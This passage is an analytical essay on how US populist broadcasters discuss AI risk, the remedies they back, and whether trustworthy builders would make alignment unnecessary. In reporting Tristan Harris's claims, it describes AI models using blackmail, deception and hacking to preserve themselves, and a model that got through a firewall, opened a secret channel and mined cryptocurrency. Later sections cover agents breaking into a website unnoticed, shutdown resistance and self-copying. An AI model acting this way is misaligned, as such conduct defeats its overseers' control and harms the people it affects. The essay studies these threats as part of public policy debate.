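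War Room's *Episode 5206* (2026), broadcast on 11 March, shows how Allen and Bannon talk about AI when no scientist is present. Most of the first hour was about the American war with Iran. Bannon played a briefing by Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East. Cooper said that AI tools were doing in seconds work that used to take hours or days, and that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot".

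Allen was still worried. He described commanders using Claude with Palantir's software to search surveillance data and decide which targets to hit first. He said the decision to kill often begins with the AI, and a human then checks it. He found it "very difficult" to imagine how that check could be accurate if the human has only seconds to make it. He added that the military's policy requires a human in the loop, but the Department of War decides for itself what this means.

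Allen also corrected Bannon, who said he had read that AI carried out a thousand attacks on the first day. Allen said the press had reported that AI helped with some of the thousand attacks, and that the details were classified.

Allen's worry is a good one, and it falls somewhere between the two accounts. The targeting system he described does what the military wants, but the people formally in charge may stop exercising any judgement. A check too hurried to catch a wrongly chosen target would also fail to catch a system that had learned the wrong goal in training, though Allen did not say so.

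Bannon then turned to what he called the "bigger and more important fight about AI". He complained that Musk had shut down his safety department, and that three of the four leading AI companies were signalling that by the autumn they would reach artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that matches humans at most mental work. He asked Allen how much time was left.

The complaint about Musk's safety department only makes sense if AI is unsafe in some way, but Bannon didn't explain how. Allen responded by describing what the builders intend. He said that all the leading companies want systems that copy every human capability, and then want to "replace every human being on earth, economically, maybe socially". In his view, they used to admit this openly but now talk about "radical abundance" instead.

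Allen cited a study from the Center for AI Safety as evidence that replacement was getting closer. The study looked at how far OpenAI's GPT models had advanced in reading, mathematics, reasoning and memory. The center is a research nonprofit best known for a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Allen admitted that the companies might never manage a total replacement, but said "we know that they want to".

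His other example came from a hospital's administrative office, where a sign read "think less GPT more". That is alarming, but the staff are giving up their judgement because their employer wants them to, and a chatbot that answers their questions is working as its makers intended.

The programme also played a clip, apparently of Allen speaking for Humans First, the campaign group he started. He imagined children growing up with an AI companion that watches them and reports back "to the boss man in Silicon Valley". The companion in this example is entirely loyal to its owner. He then described AI as a creature with its own consciousness, more powerful than any human being, "at least in the imagination of those pushing it".

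Nobody in the hour said that AI might escape its builders. Allen did mention a machine with a mind of its own, but as something the builders believe in, and he left open whether it could exist. He fears what people will do because of that belief. He expressed the same fear in 2023, when he warned of a techno-religion.

A few weeks later, around 8 April, Allen returned to talk about a new Anthropic model called Mythos. According to the summary of War Room's *Episode 5284*, he discussed its "autonomous hacking capabilities" and how regulation might deal with them. Such capabilities would be very useful for escaping developers' control, but "autonomous" means only that the model needs little help. It could still be following someone's instructions. If a thief told a model to break into a bank and it did so by itself, that would be misuse rather than an escape.

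### Carlson, Beck and Jones

Tucker Carlson, the former Fox News host, had Musk on his show in 2023, where Musk warned that AI could destroy civilisation. When Carlson interviewed Sam Altman in September 2025, he began by asking whether ChatGPT was alive. Altman said no, because it does nothing until someone asks it to. If that were the whole truth, there would be little reason to fear AI acting on its own.

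Carlson then spent much of his time on morality. According to Scraps from the Loft's *The Altman-Carlson Interview*, he pressed Altman on what ChatGPT should tell people about suicide. He also asked who had decided what the system would treat as right and wrong, and Altman replied that people should hold him accountable for those decisions.

Carlson's question is fair. Stokes quotes a paper in which OpenAI acknowledges that its training method fits a model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly the company's own researchers and the workers it pays to rate answers. But in his questions, Carlson assumes that somebody can choose the machine's values and make the machine keep them. A safety researcher would have asked Altman how he knew that the training had worked.

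Glenn Beck, who founded Blaze Media, has warned about AI for years. In *MIT professor's 4 critical steps to stop AI from hijacking humanity* (Blaze Media, probably 2025), he says that Altman "believes he's creating God" and that many people in Silicon Valley want to meet a God of their own making. His guest, again Tegmark, warned that a machine far smarter than humans would put humanity in deeper trouble than anyone can imagine.

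Bannon accuses the builders of hoping AI will save them from death, and for that they need it to obey. Beck accuses Altman of wanting to meet God, and people who want that from AI presumably don't plan to control it. If Beck is right, the builders might hand over control on purpose. The article's headline, however, refers to "hijacking", which suggests a less voluntary loss of control.

Alex Jones's view is less clear. In 2025 Allen told Salon that Jones was on the fringe of the right and took the idea of the singularity "entirely too seriously". Salon defines the singularity as the point when AI can improve itself, which sets off an uncontrollable cascade of advances. Someone who believes in the singularity might well think that AI will escape its builders.

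But Jones might equally think that the elite will use the cascade to become immortal, as in *Endgame*. In Salon's definition, "uncontrollable" describes the pace of technology, which can advance faster than anyone can follow while owners still control each machine. Allen's remark also comes from a rival commentator, and it describes how strongly Jones believes something, not what he expects to happen.

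### A former Google employee on Megyn Kelly's show

Both dangers came up in a single programme, Megyn Kelly's *James Comey and Violent Threats Against Trump* (2026), broadcast on 29 April. Kelly is another former Fox News host. Her guest, Tristan Harris, worked on design ethics at Google and now runs the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns for safer AI.

According to the episode's summary, Harris told Kelly that recent models had tried blackmail, deception and hacking to preserve themselves, which suggested that controls were failing before the companies had released the systems. He described a model at the Chinese company Alibaba that got through a firewall, set up a secret channel and mined cryptocurrency.

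Harris also discussed the builders, mentioning Thiel's hesitation over whether the human race should endure. He argued that AI companies are trying to replace all human labour because nothing less would justify the hundreds of billions invested, which is a commercial motive that doesn't require transhumanist beliefs.

To explain how AI might take over, he used a comparison from the historian Yuval Harari. In the traditional story, a British king hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight for him, and they took the country. The mercenaries obeyed the king at first, and he wrongly assumed that they always would.

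Kelly herself sounded alarmed before Harris came on. She spoke of a "monster" that might kill everyone and wondered whether the genie was already out of the bottle. At the same time, she mentioned the five companies pushing AI and the "bad ethical actors who have their hands on it". She had just watched a documentary in which Harris appears, so some of her alarm may have come from him.

### Hosts and guests

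The table lists the main statements by date. An empty cell means only that the remarks quoted above contain nothing on that subject.

| Speaker | Date and setting | On control | On the builders' motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, as Allen describes him | June 2025, Salon | Takes the singularity "entirely too seriously" | |
| Beck | Probably 2025, with Tegmark | | Altman thinks he is creating God |
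| Bannon | September 2025, conference speech | Nobody understands the downside | |
| Carlson | September 2025, with Altman | Asks whether ChatGPT is alive | Asks who chose its morals |
| Tegmark (guest) | 22 October 2025, War Room | Nobody knows how to control superintelligence | "Transhumanist craziness" |
| Bannon | 22 October 2025, War Room | | Greed and power |
| Bannon | 6 November 2025, War Room | The builders are "out of control" | |
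| Bannon | December 2025, with Stokes | "Summoning the demon"; nobody can reverse it | Tech bros want to run the country; man is playing God |
| Bannon and Allen | 27 January 2026, *The Last Invention* | The public will lose its autonomy | "Techno-feudalism" |
| Allen | 11 March 2026, War Room | Commanders have too little time to check AI's choices | The companies want to replace everyone |
| Allen | About 8 April 2026, War Room | A new model can hack autonomously | |
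| Kelly | 29 April 2026, her own show | The genie may be out of the bottle | Bad actors have their hands on AI |
| Harris (guest) | 29 April 2026, Kelly's show | Models deceive and hack to preserve themselves | Only replacing all labour would repay investors |

Two guests, Tegmark and Harris, made the plainest statements about control. The hosts' remarks are vaguer or more figurative, and several are about something else. Hosts and guests differ much less in what they say about motives. Tegmark, for example, was rude about transhumanists, as Bannon was.

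Broadcasters also tend to say less about losing control of AI when no technical guest is present. The subject was missing from Bannon's remarks of 6 November and from the first hour of the March episode, and he only hinted at it when he spoke to Stokes. The guests may not be the cause, however, because hosts invite people like Tegmark when superintelligence is in the news, and that news may also prompt the talk of control.

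Bannon himself still dwelt on greed and power, even with Tegmark, a physicist, on the programme to explain that nobody could control superintelligence. A technical guest seems to affect what the audience hears more than what the host says.

Allen is the only regular who can make the argument unaided. He explained Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's case clearly in 2023 and has since interviewed Soares. If he left it out on 11 March, he may have been short of time because of war news, or he may still have thought, as he did in 2023, that talk of killer AI distracts people from what the builders are already doing.

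## What remedies do they back, and would these bind builders they trust?

Bannon has signed a proposal that would stop everyone, including people he likes, from building superintelligence. He has also called for measures that would mainly change who owns AI or who approves it. The two kinds of remedy are compatible, but they guard against different dangers, and which danger a measure addresses is usually clear only from its exact terms.

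### A ban for everyone

Beck and Bannon both signed the petition of 22 October 2025, according to Hardin (2026) in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, a press release from the organisers.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is a single sentence with a short preamble. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

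This remedy applies to every builder, so a firm run entirely by devout populists would have to wait as long as OpenAI. It would bind even builders that populists trust, because the first condition concerns what scientists know, whoever the builders are.

A signature is weaker evidence of what the signatory believes. The preamble mentions worries ranging from "human economic obsolescence" to loss of control and extinction, so someone who cared only about jobs could sincerely sign. The signatories also disagreed about whether they were asking for a ban. In the press release, Tegmark said that experts "want to ban it", while the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that this was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures.

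Bannon objects on religious grounds to creating superintelligence at all, but the Statement he signed would allow it once scientists were satisfied and the public agreed.

In March 2026 Bannon signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a much more detailed document from the same organisers. It repeats the call for a prohibition and adds 32 other clauses, several of them about keeping AI under human control. Powerful systems must have an off-switch, and nobody may design them to copy themselves, "autonomously self-improve" or resist being shut down. Independent reviewers must examine a highly autonomous system before anyone develops it, unless it is obvious that people could control it.

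The transhumanist story appears in the preamble, which warns of an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity. But under the clauses on control, a company would need an off-switch whatever its leaders thought of transhumanism. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman also signed, so at least one of the people the rules would restrain supported them.

By signing the 33-clause document, Bannon has committed himself to the loss-of-control account more clearly than he has in his quoted on-air remarks. It is debatable how much weight this deserves, since few people who sign a document that long care equally about every clause.

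### The letter to Trump

In May 2026, Bannon and other Trump allies sent the president a letter with a narrower aim, government testing and approval of "potentially dangerous" AI systems. Allen's campaign group, Humans First, organised it. The signatories included Amy Kremer, the Tea Party activist who chairs the group, and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI. WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems* reports that about three dozen church leaders also signed.

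They wanted an executive order requiring "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval of potentially dangerous frontier AI systems" before companies deploy them. Frontier systems are the most capable ones. Bannon told Axios that the letter "takes us next level".

The dangers they described are mostly forms of misuse. Axios quotes them on systems that can, or soon will, "assist in designing bioweapons, breaking into critical infrastructure, or manipulating financial markets". Gizmodo's *Steve Bannon Petitions Trump to Review New AI Models Before Their Release* quotes a longer list that includes election integrity and national defence. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* adds the complaint that some companies have discussed selling their best systems to countries with different values. None of these passages mentions an AI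 that acts against its builders.

The tests could still cover loss of control. A model that resists being switched off is "potentially dangerous" on any reasonable reading, and government testers could check for that when they check whether it could design a virus. Under the letter's proposal, the testers would decide whether to do so.

The Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the signatories also compared AI to nuclear materials, which governments strictly control, and to aviation systems, which they rigorously certify. These comparisons imply different reasons for testing. Governments control nuclear materials largely because of who might get hold of them, but they certify aircraft because even honest, well-meaning manufacturers sometimes build unsafe ones. If AI is like aircraft in this respect, trustworthy builders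 need inspection too.

The government's inspectors might arrive too late. A company trains a model, and may use it internally for months, before releasing it, and during that time the model could deceive its engineers or copy itself elsewhere. The Declaration's timing is better because its reviewers would start before development.

The proposed rule would bind every company. "We know that we cannot trust these companies to police themselves," the signatories wrote, and they opposed giving any private corporation "unilateral authority" over deployment. They trusted the government, or at least this one, to decide which models were safe.

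### Half the shares

Many populists would rather deal with the companies' size and ownership, for example by breaking up the largest ones. Bannon partly supported this approach when he signed the Declaration, which includes a clause that "AI monopolies that concentrate power, stifle innovation, and imperil entrepreneurship" should "be avoided". The clause does not require any company to be broken up.

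A break-up would make it harder for one company to dominate everyone else, whether or not its managers were decent people. It would do much less to prevent loss of control. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, the smaller companies wouldn't know either, and competition would tempt them to hurry. They might be unable to afford the computing power for the most dangerous systems, which would help for a while, but only as a side effect.

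Another option is for the public to own part of the companies. On 2 June 2026 Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, announced a bill to take half the stock of the largest AI companies for a public fund. Three days later Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in them too. Nolan (2026), in *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?*, reported that Bannon "went further" than Sanders by arguing that the government should make AI companies hand over 50 percent of their equity. This does not seem to go further. Sanders's measure is a tax, but the companies would pay it in shares, as Lichtenberg (2026) explained in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*.

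Trump had in mind a milder version that OpenAI had been promoting, under which companies would donate shares voluntarily. Some industry sources told Nolan to expect between 1 and 5 percent. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) attributed his interest to "a dealmaker's eye for profit" rather than populism. He gave a similar explanation himself, saying "The public will become very rich" (quoted in Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Reveals Controversial Plan to Make Americans ‘Very Rich’*).

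Whether public ownership would reduce the risk of losing control depends mostly on the fund's voting power. Sanders's fund would have voting shares and board seats, so it could tell a company to slow down, spend more on safety or cancel a model. A fund that held its shares passively would only collect dividends. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that neither Sanders nor the administration had settled basic matters such as who would sit on the fund's board.

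Even a fund with votes might not use them for safety. Lichtenberg cites internal documents in which OpenAI projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026. New part-owners whom the president had told to expect riches might well want such a company to move faster. And even a majority of shareholders can't make a machine controllable if the engineers don't know how.

As a remedy for a hostile elite, public ownership makes more sense, because it takes money and power from the people Bannon distrusts. But it also gives power to whoever runs the government. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and could leave Americans with a Chinese-style social credit system. A commentary in Jewish World Review reminded Trump's supporters that the administration "will eventually change". A populist who wants the state to own half of OpenAI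 has to accept that a president from the other party may control that stake.

### Cutting off China

The remedy Bannon describes most vividly applies only to Chinese builders. In September 2026 he urged the United States to "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem of artificial intelligence" from the Chinese Communist Party. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, quotes his list: "No chips, no black marketed chips, no free ride off American technology."

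Export controls alone would not bind every builder, since American companies could carry on as before, with less competition. Many supporters of the controls want exactly that. The Office of Senator Banks' *JUST IN* (2026) reproduces an article in which Representative Brian Mast argues for keeping advanced chips from China so that America can "stay ahead in this race". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also seems to regard America as the trusted builder. Responsible Statecraft quotes him as saying that the "real threat to AI safety" is letting any other nation set the global standard.

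Bannon's quarantine of China could buy time for the limits he also wants at home. People who oppose a slowdown usually say that China would overtake America, and China would find that harder without advanced chips. But the time would be useful only if Americans used it to slow down or to learn how to control their systems. If they used it to build superintelligence first, the system that escaped human control would be American instead of Chinese.

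Sanders would also use export controls. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of his bill with Representative Greg Casar, lists them alongside international agreements as ways of preventing superintelligence "anywhere in the world". These controls could be the same as Bannon's, but Sanders and Casar would also forbid Americans to build superintelligence.

### The Pro-Human Assembly

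Bannon made his remarks about China at the Pro-Human Assembly, a daylong meeting that the Future of Life Institute held in Washington on 15 September 2026. Sanders spoke just before him. Stan (2026) reported in *Hit the brakes* that several hundred people attended.

The weekend before the meeting, Amodei had published an essay promising to rein in Anthropic's most advanced work, and Altman and Musk had endorsed it. Amodei said he was doing this because AI was getting better at improving itself, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into the website of Hugging Face, another AI company, without anyone noticing at the time. Bannon told Axios that "the Oligarchs" were finally having to admit that they had "lied from the beginning about the dangers of acceleration with zero guardrails".

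Sanders warned that if AI surpasses human intelligence, "this technology will escape human control with potentially catastrophic consequences," according to *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026). Bannon then took the stage and praised him for "a great job of summarizing the risk".

This is probably the closest Bannon has come to endorsing the claim that AI could escape. But he didn't repeat the claim, and Sanders had also talked about jobs and the few very rich people who make the decisions. In his own speech, Bannon accused the companies of wanting to "socialize all the risk" and "keep all the upside". He also mentioned the "bottomless pit abyss of the downside", which could refer to almost any harm.

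The two men disagreed about who should act. Sanders wanted Congress to legislate and Trump to negotiate a treaty with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. His unusually strict bill with Casar would apply to any "person or entity", however trustworthy. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty". The bill would ban systems that match human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and any system capable of planning and carrying out "the disempowerment of humanity". A new federal agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as "subverting shutdown commands".

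Bannon thought legislation would take too long. "This is going to have to be executive action," he said.

### Relying on one president

He had a point about Congress. Shepard and Birnbaum reported that the House was about to leave Washington until after the November elections and was unlikely to pass anything on AI soon. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, was open to some guardrails but ruled out a moratorium because "we will lose the race". Anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years has good reason to look for something faster than legislation. In principle, an executive order could bind every company as firmly as a statute.

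Bannon was asking for a remedy from a president who had dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as "a hoax" the day before Bannon spoke, and who had rejected new federal guardrails.

Trump's government had already changed its mind more than once. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes how a new frontier model later led officials to reconsider. By late May 2026 Trump seemed close to signing an order, but he held back. The headline on Kahn (2026) was *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*. The order he signed on 2 June asked companies to submit advanced models for a 30-day review before release. Lichtenberg stresses that it was "asking — not requiring".

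Trump's government had kept the framework for the reviews confidential, and on 9 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies wrote to him urging him to publish it. Because the reviews were secret and voluntary, the public could not easily tell whether they were rigorous or went easy on the president's friends.

In January 2026 Bannon interviewed Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell, the Daily Signal's White House correspondent, about what he called "by far the most vicious and probably most important fight" he had seen in Washington. Perrotta (2026) reports in *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House’s AI Divide With Steve Bannon* that Mitchell described four coalitions competing to influence Trump on AI. One, led by the investor Marc Andreessen, wanted to speed AI up. The other three opposed this out of concern for jobs, national security against China, and children.

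As Mitchell described them, none of the four was there to argue that AI might escape its builders' control. A president who decides by listening to whoever reaches him may not hear about a danger that no faction is raising. A law with written tests for loss of control would at least require someone to check for it.

A president who can approve AI models can also use that power for other ends. Gizmodo noted that by May 2026 the administration had taken only one significant action against an AI company, which was to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic had objected to domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government was punishing a builder for keeping too many restrictions, the opposite of what Bannon called for in his letter.

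Relying on Trump also fits oddly with the Declaration, which says that decisions about AI's role in transforming society need democratic support, "not unilateral corporate or government decree". Bannon could reply that voters elected Trump, and that an order to stop something dangerous is less of an imposition than an order to build it. But Trump could change his mind, and a successor could cancel the order on the first day in office, so it is a poor remedy for a danger that Bannon says "can't be reversed".

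### Building a better AI

Some people on the right would rather have their own AI. Musk said on Carlson's Fox News programme in April 2023 that he would start "TruthGPT", which would try to understand the nature of the universe, and that this might be "the best path to safety". He argued that such an AI would probably not wipe people out, because it would find them interesting (Fox News, *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson*).

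Unlike most ideas for a politically acceptable chatbot, this one addresses loss of control. Musk wanted a goal that would keep people safe even if they could no longer give the machine orders. The goal isn't very reassuring, because an AI could find people interesting and still harm them, as biologists sometimes do with mice. Musk also didn't explain how he would make sure the system had learned to pursue truth rather than something that merely looked like truth in training. The agent that looked for its coin in the wrong place had the same problem with a far simpler goal.

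Fortune (2023) reported that Musk also meant to counter what he saw as a liberal bias in ChatGPT, and this was the aim Carlson took up. Discussing the interview on another Fox programme, Carlson passed on Musk's warning that AI could destroy everything and was "as dangerous as nuclear weapons". But he thought the deeper problem was that AI would "control our understanding of reality" dishonestly, because somebody could program it to lie "for political effect", and "not simply that it will become autonomous and turn us all into slaves".

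Carlson mentioned loss of control in plain words, which few hosts do, but in the same sentence he moved on to the danger of left-wing programmers teaching chatbots to lie. Hiring programmers with different politics could fix that problem, but their politics would hardly matter if the machine became autonomous. Musk's company later built the chatbot Grok, which has not always behaved as he wished.

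Trump turned a similar idea into policy in July 2025 with an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Under the order, federal agencies should buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". This applies to any company that wants the government's business, including Musk's. But the order concerns what a model says about contested subjects, and a model that is neutral about race and sex could still plan to copy itself onto another server. The New Republic complained that neutrality under the order is "defined by whoever's in power". Conservatives might share that worry, since they could lose a future election.

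Gab, a social network popular with the far right, has its own chatbots. In 2023 its founder, Andrew Torba, urged Christians to enter the AI arms race. His proposal would add a builder to the race without requiring any others to leave.

On 27 October 2025, five days after the Statement appeared with his name on it, Beck announced a gentler project, an online library of American historical documents with an AI librarian called George. According to Deseret News (2025), George would draw its answers only from the writings of George Washington and his fellow Founding Fathers, and from books and sermons they are likely to have known. Beck had long warned that AI might help to rewrite history, and he hoped to preserve it with George and a "digital vault" that nobody could tamper with.

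Beck's support for George, a chatbot that discusses the Founding Fathers, is consistent with the statement he had signed against superintelligence. The statement's preamble speaks well of AI tools, and a chatbot like George poses no risk of taking over the world. Beck's reason for expecting people to trust George is revealing. He promised that it would work "without hallucination" because it would run on an isolated server "where every document is memorized verbatim".

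Even with every word of a document available, a language model can summarise it wrongly or apply it to something its author never considered. Gizmodo's *Glenn Beck Is Giving American History the Grokipedia Treatment* describes a preview in which Beck's digital Washington, George, said that "America's biggest problem isn't political or economic, it's all moral". Washington died in 1799 and left no papers on the America of 2025, so the diagnosis must have come from something other than his papers. Gizmodo's writer thought it came from Beck, which would mean George was doing what its builder wanted. If the writer was wrong, Beck had less control over George than he supposed.

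### Which builders would they trust?

Remedies of this kind need a builder whom the audience trusts, and the populist right can't agree on one. Carlson sympathetically described Musk as a man who had paid for OpenAI's early work in order to control it and then had it "taken away from him". Bannon calls Musk evil. Andreessen's coalition wants American companies in general to go faster, while Bannon wouldn't trust them "to do anything". Beck responded by building his own AI, which he called "independent" and "proprietary" in a passage that The Post Millennial quotes.

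The disagreement may be useful, because someone who trusts no builder has a reason to want rules for all of them. Bannon's distrust of nearly everyone in Silicon Valley may help explain why he signs such broad prohibitions. But broadcasters who want a ban because they distrust the people in charge could stop supporting it if people they trusted took over.

The table applies the last two checks to each remedy and sorts them by the danger they deal with.

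| Remedy | Does it bind every builder? | Would it still be needed if trusted people built AI? | What it deals with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence Statement | Yes | Yes | Loss of control |
| Declaration's clauses on control | Yes | Yes | Loss of control |
| Testing and approval before release | Every private company | Yes, if AI is like an aircraft | Either, depending on the tests |
| Public stakes with votes | Only the largest companies | Yes, if the fund votes for safety | Either, depending on the votes |
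| Public stakes without votes | Only the largest companies, or volunteers | Only to share the money | Ownership |
| Breaking up companies | Only the largest companies | Yes, to limit any one company's power | Ownership |
| Cutting off China | No | Only to buy time for limits at home | Either, depending on what America does next |
| Musk's truth-seeking AI | No | It relies on a trusted builder | Loss of control for Musk, values for Carlson |
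| "Woke AI" order | Every seller to federal agencies | No, if they share the buyer's values | Values |
| Gab's chatbots and Beck's George | No | They rely on a trusted builder | Values |

Both texts that deal directly with loss of control came from the Future of Life Institute. Bannon signed both and Beck signed the first. When the broadcasters describe remedies in their own words, they talk about equity, Chinese chips, the president's approval and the Founding Fathers. People rarely draft the petitions they sign, so this difference doesn't make the signatures insincere. But at the Assembly, where the Institute had gathered an audience to hear about keeping AI under human control, Bannon could have asked for anything, and his first request was about China.

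## If trustworthy people ran AI, would alignment still matter?

Anyone who expects better people to make AI safe is relying on a short argument:

1. AI does what its builders want.
2. The harm from AI comes from what its builders want.
3. So AI would be safe if its builders wanted good things.

Broadcasters rarely state the assumption that AI will obey whoever controls it. But the warning that transhumanist elites will use AI as a weapon depends on that assumption, and so does the hope of beating Silicon Valley with a more virtuous company.

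The first premise has to be true of superintelligence as well as today's chatbots. It also has to be about what builders want, which can differ from what they tell a machine to do. King Midas, for example, asked that everything he touched turn to gold, but he didn't want that to include his food.

The second premise must hold for all serious harm, which is doubtful even if AI is perfectly obedient. A kind employer who automates her office may still put forty people out of work. But well-meaning people can notice such harm and tell the machine to do something else, as long as it still obeys them. The argument therefore depends mostly on the first premise.

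Experts disagree about whether people could control advanced AI. In Field's survey, 51 percent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs. Respondents also rated their agreement that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. The average was 3.4 out of 5 among those who wanted artificial general intelligence soon, and 1.8 among those who never wanted it. The first group may want the technology because they think they could switch it off, or wanting it may lead them to think so.

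The disagreement over AI's existential risk doesn't seem to be about morals. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the premises behind opinions that guests gave on Lex Fridman's podcast. Optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks people exaggerate the catastrophic risks, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about questions such as how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from a failure. Guests on one podcast aren't a random sample, but these two men would still disagree if each had the other's moral values.

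### Grown rather than designed

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known attack on the first premise in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bannon was among the people who praised the book, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026; So8res is Soares's name on LessWrong). Soares also made the argument to conservatives in an interview for The American Conservative's *TAC Right Now*.

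Their argument starts with how engineers make AI. Programmers write the instructions in a conventional program, so when it misbehaves they can look for the faulty line. A modern AI model instead consists mostly of numbers, often many billions of them, which are set through training. Engineers start with random numbers and have the model attempt a task, such as predicting the next word of a text. A procedure called gradient descent then nudges each number in the direction that would have slightly improved the result, and this process is repeated an enormous number of times. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* likens this to growing an organism rather than engineering a machine.

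The engineers choose the task, the examples and what counts as doing better, but the training procedure sets the numbers that make up the model. The engineers can't reliably read the model's goals from those numbers. Many goals could produce the same good behaviour in training, and the procedure has no way to select the one the engineers had in mind. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and produced a species that invented contraception.

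This process has no obvious way to pass a builder's good character on to the AI. Yudkowsky and Soares write that "the AI's preferences aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest" in *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, a page on the book's website about whether "good guys" should try to win the race.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI engineers don't yet know what careful work would consist of, so the extra care that might be expected of good people would help less than it would in most industries. Scientists understood the Chernobyl nuclear reactor, and its operators had safety manuals, which they neglected. Nobody has written the equivalent manual for superintelligence. Engineers usually learn to write such manuals by trial and error, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the first serious error with a superintelligence would kill everyone.

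They therefore think it is too early to ask whose values an AI should have. *Aligned to whom?*, another page on the site, calls this a problem they "would love to have". They also think it is dangerous to dwell on the question now, because people who believe that the first builder gets to decide what superintelligence does will race to be first. Superintelligence, they write, is "a suicide button, and not a genie in a lamp". If they are right, a patriotic company that rushes to build superintelligence to keep it out of the wrong hands is making things worse.

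*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, is a useful check on all this because the reviewer agrees with about half of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The reviewer objects that they barely defend one premise they need, that nobody can build a superintelligence without giving it long-term goals of its own. The reviewer suspects that most sensible people who disagree with them are imagining a much better version of ChatGPT that still only answers questions.

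The reviewer also points out that training makes some behaviour reliable. A chatbot will answer four every time it is asked for two plus two, but it is much less reliable at avoiding flattery. Nobody knows whether training AI to spare humanity would be more like teaching it arithmetic or more like teaching it not to flatter, and the reviewer finished the book as uncertain about this as before.

That uncertainty weakens the case for changing the builders. Yudkowsky and Soares need near certainty to justify their book's title, but a substantial chance that builders won't get what they want is enough to undermine the first premise. The reviewer, who doubts much of the book, still calls it insane to rush ahead while alignment is unsolved.

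### How much would better builders help?

A small calculation shows how the two dangers fit together. Let *c* be the chance of a catastrophic loss of control, and let *m* be the chance that builders who keep control do catastrophic harm with it. Builders can do deliberate harm through AI only if they have kept control, so the total risk is

*c* + (1 − *c*)*m*

Suppose, purely for illustration, that *c* is 0.2 and *m* is 0.5. The builders lose control in 20 percent of cases. They keep it in the other 80 percent, and half of those also end in catastrophe, which adds 40 percent. The total risk is 0.6.

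If perfectly benign builders replaced them, *m* would be zero and the risk would fall to 0.2. That is a big improvement, but the risk is still far too high. If the new builders were so sure of their own virtue that they rushed, and *c* rose to 0.4, the total risk would be 0.4 and half the improvement would be lost.

| Illustrative case | *c* | *m* | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad builders, AI hard to control | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
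| Benign builders, equally careful | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Benign builders in a hurry | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Bad builders, alignment solved | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bad builders, AI easy to control | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| Benign builders, AI easy to control | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |

The populists' case is strongest in the last two rows, where AI is easy to control and replacing the builders cuts the risk from 0.51 to 0.02. So someone who wants new builders and someone who wants alignment research may have the same opinion of Sam Altman and differ only about *c*.

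Under the formula, alignment would still matter if trustworthy people ran AI, and it would matter more than with bad builders. Solving alignment completely cuts the risk from 0.2 to zero with benign builders, but only from 0.6 to 0.5 with the bad ones, because in half the cases where they would have lost control they now do deliberate harm instead. In general, each point taken off *c* takes 1 − *m* points off the total risk.

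Better people can even increase the risk if the people they replace were not very bad. Suppose *m* was 0.1 and *c* was 0.2, for a total of 0.28. Benign newcomers who reduced *m* to zero but raised *c* to 0.3 would increase the total to 0.3.

The formula counts all catastrophes as equal, though humanity might recover from a tyranny and could not recover from extinction. It covers only one group of builders, but several companies are racing to build AI. It omits harm done by customers and by people who steal the AI. It also treats *c* and *m* as independent, though a plotter who relies on AI to seize power may raise both.

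### Do builders get what they want?

Nobody knows the true value of *c*. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. Still, there is plenty of evidence about whether builders get the behaviour they want from today's models.

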